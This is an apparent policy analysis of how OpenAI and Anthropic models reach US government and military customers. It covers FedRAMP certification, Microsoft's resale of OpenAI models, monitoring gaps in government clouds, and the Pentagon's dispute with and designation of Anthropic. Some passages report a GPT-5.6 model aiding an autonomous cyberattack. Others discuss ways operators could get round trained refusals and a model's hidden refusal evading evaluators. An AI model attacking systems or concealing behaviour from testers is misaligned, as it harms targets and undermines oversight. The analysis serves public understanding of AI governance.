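*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by early November, Perplexity, an AI search company, had become the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 20x rules. OpenAI still had only a pilot approval at Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot approval at Class B. Companies including Anthropic had begun the process for nearly 100 products. Anthropic is seeking Moderate approval for Claude Enterprise and has given no date.

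At the Moderate level, this weakens the cloud providers' position. An agency can buy ChatGPT from OpenAI without going through Amazon or Microsoft, and OpenAI can add models and features by notifying agencies itself. OpenAI may still sell through a reseller, and it lists the distributor Carahsoft as one way to buy, but a distributor can handle the order without running the model.

Cloud providers keep their advantage with more sensitive data. No company yet has a 20x certification at Class D, the old High level, and OpenAI's models reached that level through Amazon. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced approval for FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 on 25 June, two months after OpenAI won its own Moderate approval. So a developer that wants to serve the military's controlled but unclassified work still has good reason to use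 a cloud provider, even if it can sell directly to a civilian agency with less sensitive data.

Faster approval is risky if nobody has time to check the evidence properly. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) notes that FedRAMP was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. Automated evidence may reveal a badly configured server sooner than an annual report would, but it is less clear that it would have settled the reviewers' questions about how Microsoft's sprawling system worked.

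### Security and permitted use

The analyst who wants a list of likely protesters could make it on a fully certified service. An assessor would ask whether the analyst logged in securely and whether outsiders could steal the list. Whether the agency should be making such a list is a matter for the law, the agency's own rules and the developer's usage policy, not FedRAMP. AWS says that Bedrock's certification covers secure transmission, access controls, encryption, monitoring and the environment in which its hosted models run. Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to police forces, also has a pilot certification.

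FedRAMP doesn't assess how a model behaves either. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available in its approved service only weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models helped carry out an autonomous cyberattack, by Kelley's account. The attack may have given an agency reason to hesitate, but it wasn't evidence that outsiders could read the agency's files, which is the kind of risk FedRAMP assesses.

The security rules can make it harder for a developer to enforce its usage policy. If a developer wanted to read federal prompts, the systems it used to read them would handle federal data, so it would have to bring those systems inside the authorization boundary, secure them to the same standard and submit them to assessment. It would cost the developer far less to let the cloud provider keep the prompts.

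### Approval as a means of pressure

FedRAMP can revoke a certification, and a service without one loses much of its federal market. Its threats to do so have been over administrative failures. In July 2026, FedRAMP sent a test message to every certified service, and ten of 662 failed to answer, including one run by Accenture's federal business (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP said it would revoke their certifications on 5 August unless they produced a plan by 4 August. It has also threatened to revoke the certification of any service that doesn't adopt its new rules for fixing security flaws by March 2027. Both demands apply to every supplier, whatever its usage policy.

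Anthropic's route to FedRAMP High stayed open in 2026, even though the company would have been the obvious target for anyone who wanted to use FedRAMP to punish a developer. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use, and government purchasing platforms removed Claude. In September, Anthropic's head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that any agency requiring FedRAMP High could use Fable 5.1 in Claude for Government, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

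Timing could explain why OpenAI has a 20x certification and Anthropic does not, and nothing in the dates suggests that officials have held Anthropic back. OpenAI entered through the pilot, with priority from August 2025. The full Class C route opened only on 31 August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and the first certification took about two months.

Anthropic's dependence on resellers may also have protected it. Anthropic has no FedRAMP certification to revoke, so officials would have had to act against Amazon, Google or Palantir. Revoking Bedrock's certification, for example, would also have cut agencies off from OpenAI's models and Amazon's own. Officials could have asked the cloud providers to remove only Claude, but that would have been a request about one product, not a finding about the cloud's security. Once Anthropic has its own certification, it will be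 easier for officials to act against Anthropic alone.

An agency that objects to a developer can refuse to issue its own authority to operate, or stop buying, without FedRAMP's help. The 2025 priority scheme suggests a less direct form of pressure. Faster security review depended on being in GSA's contract catalogue, and GSA has since drafted contract terms on how the government may use AI. If FedRAMP also requires a catalogue listing for future priority, a developer that rejects those terms could lose access to faster review as well as the sale.

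## OpenAI models on Azure: whose rules applied to military customers

Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud under Microsoft's terms. In 2023 it was marketing them to the Pentagon on those terms, while OpenAI's usage policy banned military use. By contrast, customers who use Claude on Bedrock accept Anthropic's usage policy as part of the contract.

### OpenAI's ban and its removal

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. It then dropped "military and warfare" in an unannounced rewrite of the policy, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new policy still barred users from harming themselves or others and from developing or using weapons.

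OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer and easier to apply. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, wouldn't say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Felix later added that OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update allowed it "to have these discussions". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized legality over safety, because developing weapons and fighting wars can both be lawful.

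The scope of the old ban is unclear. Because it was listed under activities with a high risk of physical harm, OpenAI could have read it as forbidding combat uses but allowing military paperwork. In 2023, The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest grew, and the company would not say.

### Microsoft's pitch to the Pentagon

On 7 June 2023, Microsoft opened GPT-4 and GPT-3 to customers of Azure Government, its government cloud for unclassified work. The Defense Department was already a customer, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). The models ran in Microsoft's commercial cloud. An agency kept its files and applications in Azure Government and sent only its prompts to the models, over Microsoft's private network.

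The Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that stores the results of government-funded military research, planned to try the service straight away. An official there confirmed the plan to Bloomberg. DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon’s technical information hub* reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, the center hoped to gain insights from its scientific and technical papers. Searching a research library has little to do with warfare, so even a strict reader of OpenAI's ban might have allowed it.

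That October, at an "AI literacy" seminar for the Pentagon that the US Space Force hosted in Los Angeles, Microsoft proposed a use much closer to combat. In its slides, it suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate troop movements, artillery fire and airstrikes. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) suggested that the artificial pictures could help such software recognize targets. The journalist Jack Poulson had found the slides on the public website of a consultancy that works with the Pentagon.

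Microsoft confirmed the pitch but said it hadn't begun using DALL-E this way. It called the idea a potential use that came out of conversations with customers, although the slide listed it among "common" federal uses. OpenAI said it had no part in the presentation, hadn't discussed these uses with US defense agencies and had sold the Pentagon nothing. It did give its own presentation at the same seminar. The Pentagon didn't answer specific questions about the slides, but the idea had some support there. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, had recently suggested in an interview that synthetic images could train drones to see better.

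### Did the Pentagon use the models during the ban?

In March 2026, WIRED reported that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models in 2023, while OpenAI's ban on military use was in force. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. Microsoft confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but didn't say when the Pentagon got access. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Gizmodo.

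The 2023 statements about the research library make WIRED's account plausible because they show that a Pentagon office intended to run such an experiment, but they don't prove that it went ahead. The DALL-E slides are also genuine, but they prove only that Microsoft made a proposal. The offer and the plan are therefore firmly documented for the period of the ban, while the evidence of actual use is weaker.

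Microsoft had announced its government service publicly, and the press named a Pentagon customer within days, so Gizmodo's description of the arrangement as an apparent "workaround" may suggest more secrecy than there was. OpenAI then had seven months to object before it dropped the ban. It may have objected privately, but it had a strong reason to keep quiet because Microsoft was its largest investor.

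The clearest record of a military purchase dates from after the ban. The Intercept (2024) obtained a procurement document from US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across most of Africa. The command wanted to buy Azure services, including OpenAI's software, directly from Microsoft without seeking another provider. The document, dated 30 September, describes access to OpenAI's technology as "essential", according to the extract in Slashdot's *US Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase For War-Fighting Forces*. The purchase was worth less than $15 million for all the cloud services, so OpenAI's share could have been small. It went through Microsoft's part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

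### Why OpenAI's policy didn't reach Microsoft's customers

OpenAI's usage policy binds only those who have agreed to it. An Azure customer signs with Microsoft, whose access rules permit "all uses consistent with the Product Terms and Code of Conduct", both of which are Microsoft's own documents.

OpenAI's military ban would have applied to an Azure customer only if OpenAI's licence required Microsoft to impose it and Microsoft then wrote it into the customer's terms. Microsoft can pass on a developer's restrictions when the developer insists. Its model-specific terms for Meta's Llama models include several of Meta's restrictions, such as a rule that businesses with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's express permission. Microsoft itself hosts Llama and bills customers for it, so selling a model directly doesn't prevent Microsoft from passing on the developer's rules.

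Microsoft evidently didn't pass on OpenAI's military ban to its customers. It told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft. Those policies may have included some of the same limits as OpenAI's, but Microsoft openly promoted military uses of its AI. If the licence between the companies restricted military sales, OpenAI could have complained to Microsoft about a breach, but it would have had no contract with the Pentagon to enforce.

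OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeous said that no defense agency had partnered with the company to use its API or ChatGPT for the kind of work shown on Microsoft's slides. An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model, and OpenAI and Microsoft each ran one. Her statement could therefore be true even if a Pentagon office was sending prompts to GPT-4 through Microsoft's API.

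Bourgeous also said that OpenAI had no evidence of its models being used for battle management. This is weak reassurance, because OpenAI was badly placed to find any. Microsoft's current privacy documentation states that customers' prompts and the models' answers are not available to OpenAI, and that the models on Azure don't interact with OpenAI's own services. At the 2023 launch, Microsoft had similarly promised that data sent to the models would stay within its Azure service. OpenAI's own logs therefore would not show a forbidden use, and the company would have to learn of one from Microsoft, the customer or the press.

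### Monitoring in Azure Government

Microsoft could have kept a record of military prompts in 2023, but it advised government customers to prevent this. On the commercial cloud, Microsoft normally stores some prompts so that its staff can check them for abuse. In its launch announcement, it recommended that agencies apply to change their content filters and turn off this logging, so that none of their data would remain in the commercial cloud. This made sense for security because the commercial cloud had fewer protections than the one where the agencies kept their files. But agencies that followed the advice would also leave no stored text with Microsoft or OpenAI.

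Microsoft still knew something about what these customers were doing, because they had to describe their intended uses in their applications, which Microsoft could refuse. But this checked only what a customer said before starting, and a project can change a good deal afterwards.

Microsoft later moved the service into Azure Government itself, as it announced in *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government*. Monitoring is still more limited there than on the commercial cloud, and Microsoft tells customers in its current documentation that "not all features of Abuse Monitoring are enabled" for OpenAI models. Customers are responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect and deal with uses that break Microsoft's terms. Automated content filters stay on by default, and customers that need different ones can apply to Microsoft.

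Microsoft doesn't specify which monitoring features are missing, but an older version of its documentation, from when GPT-4o and o3-mini were on offer, suggests that human review may have been one. Microsoft said then that no OpenAI feature enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest, meaning after the request had been processed. Human reviewers on the commercial cloud work from stored prompts, so in Azure Government they would have had nothing to read. This may have changed in September 2026, when Microsoft added a service for building agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with other software. Some agent features on the commercial cloud keep a history of messages. But that history belongs to the customer's own account, and Microsoft's reviewers wouldn't necessarily have access to it.

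The filters are a poor substitute for monitoring how an agency uses a model. If an analyst asked for a list of people likely to attend a protest, the answer might contain only names, dates and neighborhoods, which a filter for violent language would not block.

This leaves the agency to police itself. It may well catch an employee who uses the model to look up a neighbor, but it is unlikely to report a project that its own leadership has approved, as with Anthropic's customer-run safeguards. Microsoft still runs the servers and can withdraw service, as it later did with an Israeli military unit, but it must first learn of the misuse.

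Agents make self-policing harder. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) describes agents that search authorized information, use approved tools and help with planning and operations. Microsoft says that people remain responsible for the important decisions. But an agency checking whether an agent has broken the rules will still have to examine the steps between those decisions, and there may be far more of them than its staff can read.

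Even less is public about the clouds for classified work. In February 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, authorized Microsoft's OpenAI service for secret data at impact level 6. Microsoft reported that the service had received approval for top-secret data shortly before. GPT-5.2 has since become available in Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds. Microsoft omits both clouds from its public comparison of Azure features and tells customers to ask their account team, so outsiders can't tell from the comparison how much abuse monitoring, if any, takes place there.

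### OpenAI's move to other clouds

OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft to reach government customers. It has its own FedRAMP approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, and since June 2026 Amazon has had approval to offer OpenAI's models in GovCloud for sensitive but unclassified military work. OpenAI also sells directly to the Pentagon. In June 2025 it announced a pilot worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it put a customized ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, for unclassified use, Gizmodo reported.

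Selling directly lets OpenAI negotiate terms with the military customer, which it could not do in 2023. It has less power over terms when it sells through Amazon's Bedrock marketplace, but customers there accept a separate contract for each third-party model, so OpenAI can attach its own usage policy, as Anthropic does for Claude. How much that policy restrains a military buyer depends on the contract's wording and any terms the buyer has negotiated. Amazon still runs the models, so moving from Azure to Bedrock doesn't by itself let OpenAI see the prompts.

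Microsoft can also still sell OpenAI's models alongside the new routes. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using its services. By then, Microsoft had been approved for about a year to offer OpenAI's models for top-secret work. If Microsoft's contracts don't contain the same restriction, an agency excluded from the direct deal could try to buy a similar model from Microsoft. OpenAI could close that gap by getting Microsoft to accept matching terms, and its other ways to sell should give it more leverage to ask for them.

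Competition also benefits customers, because an agency that can buy the same model from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon can compare their terms and monitoring and choose the least restrictive. But it may have to accept an older model. GPT-5.6, for example, was in OpenAI's own approved government service by 4 August 2026 but didn't reach Azure Government until 9 September.

Customers will find it harder to avoid the refusals OpenAI trains into a model by switching sellers if every seller receives the same version. The Pentagon has sought a different version, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), though both the Pentagon and OpenAI call the disputed document a draft.

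## Claude on classified networks: use limits without sight of the use

Microsoft didn't pass OpenAI's military ban on to its customers, but the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had to agree to Anthropic's usage policy. The policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no direct way to see whether anyone was following it.

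The fullest public account of this arrangement is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court issued it on 27 August in one of two lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Much of the technical detail comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives. Such statements would normally call for caution, but the government was contesting the case and offered no evidence against them.

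### How Claude reached the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of an application the company builds for a customer, so an officer using Claude through Palantir was mostly using Palantir's software.

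Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (February 2026) described Claude as the only AI model then available in the military's classified systems. Albergotti called it one of the few, which fits better with the approval Microsoft received a year earlier to offer OpenAI's models for secret and top-secret data. That approval doesn't show that anyone was using those models, though, and both accounts suggest that the Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude.

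Anthropic supplied the model for these deployments. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then tested each new version for security and evaluated how it behaved. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these evaluations, but it responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The model didn't change after approval. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so any change meant training a replacement, which had to go through the same tests.

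The Pentagon showed no concern about Anthropic's limits on use during this period. Its security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### Rules without monitoring

The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has only a limited form of the monitoring software, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block a request or affect the model's answer.

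Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch". On the commercial version of Bedrock, Amazon reserves the right to send developers anonymized statistics from its classifiers. A similar monthly count of high risk scores would have given Anthropic a reason to ask questions without revealing any prompts, although the Pentagon might have considered even a count too sensitive to share.

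The remaining control was the usage policy. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It kept the two bans, but the California court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic couldn't enforce technologically. Because the partners had agreed to the policy, Anthropic's first legal claim over a breach would probably have been against Palantir or Amazon. Anthropic could also have withheld its next model, but it would have needed evidence of a breach to justify either step.

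An unmonitored contract term can still influence what people do, because lawyers review projects and a breach can come out years later. The Pentagon evidently took the bans seriously, since it would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove bans it planned to ignore.

### A question to Palantir

Without logs, Anthropic could learn of a breach only if someone told it. Customers sometimes reveal their plans by asking for permission. Albergotti reports that in 2025 contractors working with federal law enforcement asked for exceptions that would have covered tasks such as surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic refused. Otherwise, Anthropic depended on the press and its partners to learn of breaches.

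On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* says the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir, but that it wasn't clear how. Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the operation, but thought it played no meaningful part in the capture.

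Albergotti reported that the raid came up soon afterwards at one of Palantir's regular check-ins with Anthropic. A Palantir executive concluded from the conversation that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in the raid. A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that the executive, alarmed that Anthropic might resist the use of its technology in a military operation, reported the conversation to the Pentagon. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), another senior official said that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, which suggested that the company "might not approve if it was". The Journal's more neutral account, as SAN relayed it, was that an Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart how the model was deployed.

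Anthropic called Albergotti's account false. It told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". It later suggested in court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

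These accounts may be compatible, since an Anthropic employee could have regarded a question about how Claude performed as technical while the Palantir executive heard it as an objection. The court record doesn't establish what the employee was concerned about, and the Pentagon identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Before the designation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

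The raid wasn't an obvious breach of the usage policy either. Capturing a foreign president isn't mass surveillance of Americans, and none of these reports describes Claude choosing targets by itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" the use, but he cited Anthropic's question as evidence that the company was a risk.

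Anthropic's partners were therefore a poor source of information about breaches. Palantir shared what it heard with its customer, and on principle it doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology. A reseller with that attitude is unlikely to volunteer that its customer has broken a developer's rules. Asking may now also endanger the developer's contract.

### The "any lawful use" directive

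The dispute over contract terms began before the raid. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. The conversation with Palantir therefore didn't start the dispute, though people briefed on that conversation told Albergotti that it led to the rupture.

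On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract to buy AI services. He also wrote that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the strategy described moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as people intend.

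The Pentagon buys many of its AI services through resellers, so the directive affects them as well as developers. A cloud provider or integrator that promises the Pentagon any lawful use of Claude can't also promise Anthropic to uphold narrower rules. It has to either persuade Anthropic to change its terms or offer the Pentagon a different model.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March, in private negotiations that the California court called respectful. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. On 2 March, while the two men were still negotiating, he made the case for the designation in a memorandum that described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found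 no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy itself. Even if the company meant only to be flexible, a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly be expected to wait for a supplier's answer. Through the calls, however, Anthropic would have learned in advance about uses it had no other way of seeing.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law can compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the formal designation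 followed within a week.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government should decide how to use its weapons and intelligence tools, within limits set by Congress and the courts rather than by an unelected company like Anthropic. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). If that is true, the bans on those uses restrict the military little, but they give a private company a say in what counts as a violation.

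According to Albergotti, military planners worried that they might rely on a product like Palantir's and then discover during an operation that a supplier's rule barred them from using it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made a similar argument in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

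Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued against autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones, though he thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted. In a January email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

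A developer knows things about its model that customers don't, because it trained the model and has studied how it fails. But that knowledge may justify a warning more easily than a ban. Albergotti compared Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which might tell the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but wouldn't demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison is partly fair, but a pilot knows roughly what a jet does at its limits, and the Pentagon itself complained in court that AI models are opaque. Targeting errors also endanger civilians, who have not agreed to take the risk.

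Amodei's argument about surveillance relied more on what the law allows. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale, and that the law did not yet account for this. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. In his emails to the Pentagon, he also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

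Anthropic's expertise gives it less authority on surveillance than on weapons, because knowing how Claude fails doesn't show what surveillance the law should allow. So the Pentagon's democratic argument is stronger against the surveillance ban than against the weapons ban. The argument's weakness is that "any lawful use" in practice often means whatever the executive branch believes is lawful. On a classified network, Congress and the courts may not learn of a practice in time to disagree.

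Amodei also said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two bans hadn't held back the military's use of its models. Government customers had given the company only positive feedback about Claude's performance, which lends his claim some support. But Anthropic couldn't see how those customers used Claude, so it also couldn't say whether anyone had broken the bans.

### What trained refusals can enforce

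Training is the one control that still works when the developer can't see how the model is used. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

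In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The court records don't describe the prompts, but questions about controlling a dangerous disease can resemble questions about spreading it. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The California court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

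A developer can thus learn something from refusals about use it can't observe, because an agency whose legitimate work is blocked has a reason to complain. Someone with a forbidden project is more likely to reword the request or switch to another model. The CDC ran into the refusals because it was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, which suggests that Claude Gov refuses less. That makes sense for intelligence work, but it also means Claude Gov has fewer trained limits on the networks where Anthropic can see the least.

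Refusals work best when the prompt reveals the harm, as a request for a nerve-agent recipe does. Whether the two disputed uses are harmful depends much more on context. An analyst might ask Claude to summarize one protester's posts and movements, which could be part of a proper counterintelligence inquiry. If the analyst repeats the request for 10,000 people in separate conversations, that is mass surveillance, but each conversation includes only one person's data. Similarly, a request to identify a rocket launcher in a photograph doesn't show whether an officer will review the answer before anyone fires.

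AI agents may be easier to restrict through training because they have more information about the task. The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could identify a military target, determine that the conditions for attack were met and launch a strike by itself. A model handling that whole sequence has good evidence that no human is deciding whether to attack. But an operator could divide the steps among several systems, or tell the model that an officer has approved the strike.

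The Pentagon's tests also limit refusals. Evaluators try the prompts they expect to use, so they would probably discover before deployment if a model refused any of those prompts. They could then ask Anthropic for changes, keep the old version or choose another developer's model. Anthropic can therefore keep an open refusal only while the Pentagon prefers Claude with that limit to the alternatives.

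A hidden refusal might survive testing, and this became the Pentagon's main argument. In March, Michael claimed that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. By the summer, the government had abandoned that claim and argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivering a new version. The California court answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to deploy it. The D.C. Circuit was less reassured because the military needs new versions. Bot Mutiny quotes it as saying that the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Neither court had evidence that Anthropic had planted a hidden refusal. Tests should catch a crude one, but they are less likely to catch one that appears only in circumstances the evaluators didn't think to imitate.

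## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the cloud companies' response

On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic publicly refused the "any lawful use" term, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. He added that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

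Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold Pentagon contracts. Read literally, the order required each of them to give up either its military work or its business with Anthropic. If they chose the Pentagon, they would have to take Claude off their marketplaces for every customer, including banks and hospitals with no military connection. Anthropic would have lost the sales route that brought in almost half of its revenue. It couldn't simply have moved those customers to its own service, because it depends on the same three companies for much of its computing power, and renting servers to Anthropic is also commercial activity. The order also covered companies far outside the technology industry. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out that a company using Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have served as a defense contractor.

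The cloud companies had financial reasons to resist. By October, Anthropic's computing commitments to them were worth about 30 times the Pentagon cloud contract in which Microsoft has a share. The comparison is rough because that contract is only part of their federal business and some of the commitments may have come after February. But a company that openly defied the defense secretary could expect trouble with its other government contracts.

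Hegseth had no legal authority for the contractor ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its August ruling that the government conceded this and did not defend the ban. But in March, government lawyers had refused to accept an injunction against it. They later argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the power to order it. The court rejected that argument and observed that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud provider would have struggled to prove that it lost a bid for this reason.

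### The formal designations and the removal of Claude

Hegseth's formal papers of 3 March were much narrower than his post and relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence work, commanding troops or operating weapons. Hegseth used it to exclude Anthropic from supplying those systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of information technology. It lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

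Both designations therefore applied to Claude when it reached the Pentagon through Amazon or Palantir. Neither stopped Amazon from selling Claude to a bank.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems. The California court dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, summarizing the D.C. Circuit's opinion, gives 6 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September. The officer also told staff to remove Anthropic from the lists and marketplaces the Pentagon uses to buy technology, and to add the prohibition to all current and future contracts with defense companies. Resellers would then have to keep Claude out of Pentagon work as a condition of their contracts, even if they disagreed with the designation.

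Hegseth still expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. In its case before the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that this requirement contradicted the ban on other contractors using Claude. The government had a practical reason for the delay, because removing a model overnight could have disrupted operations that relied on it. Even so, six more months of use is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage.

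Civilian agencies moved faster. Neither designation applied to them, but they were following Trump's order. On 27 February, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI platform for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security had told staff to block the company's tools with a firewall. The agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Claude.

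Some agencies also tried to remove Claude from their contractors' work. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub[contractor]". A reseller could therefore lose civilian government work over Claude even if it had interpreted the Pentagon's designation correctly.

### How the cloud companies read the law

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each concluded that the designation covered only Pentagon work, and they kept selling Claude to their other customers instead of following Hegseth's post literally. Amazon also helped its cloud's defense customers switch from Claude to other models.

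The wording of both laws supports this reading. Section 3252 concerns what goes into national security systems, and the Pentagon's own regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. The 2018 law concerns work for the agency. But the companies could rely on this wording only once they knew which laws Hegseth was using. Anthropic received the first formal letter on 4 March. For the five days before that, the companies had only his post, which plainly forbade all business with Anthropic.

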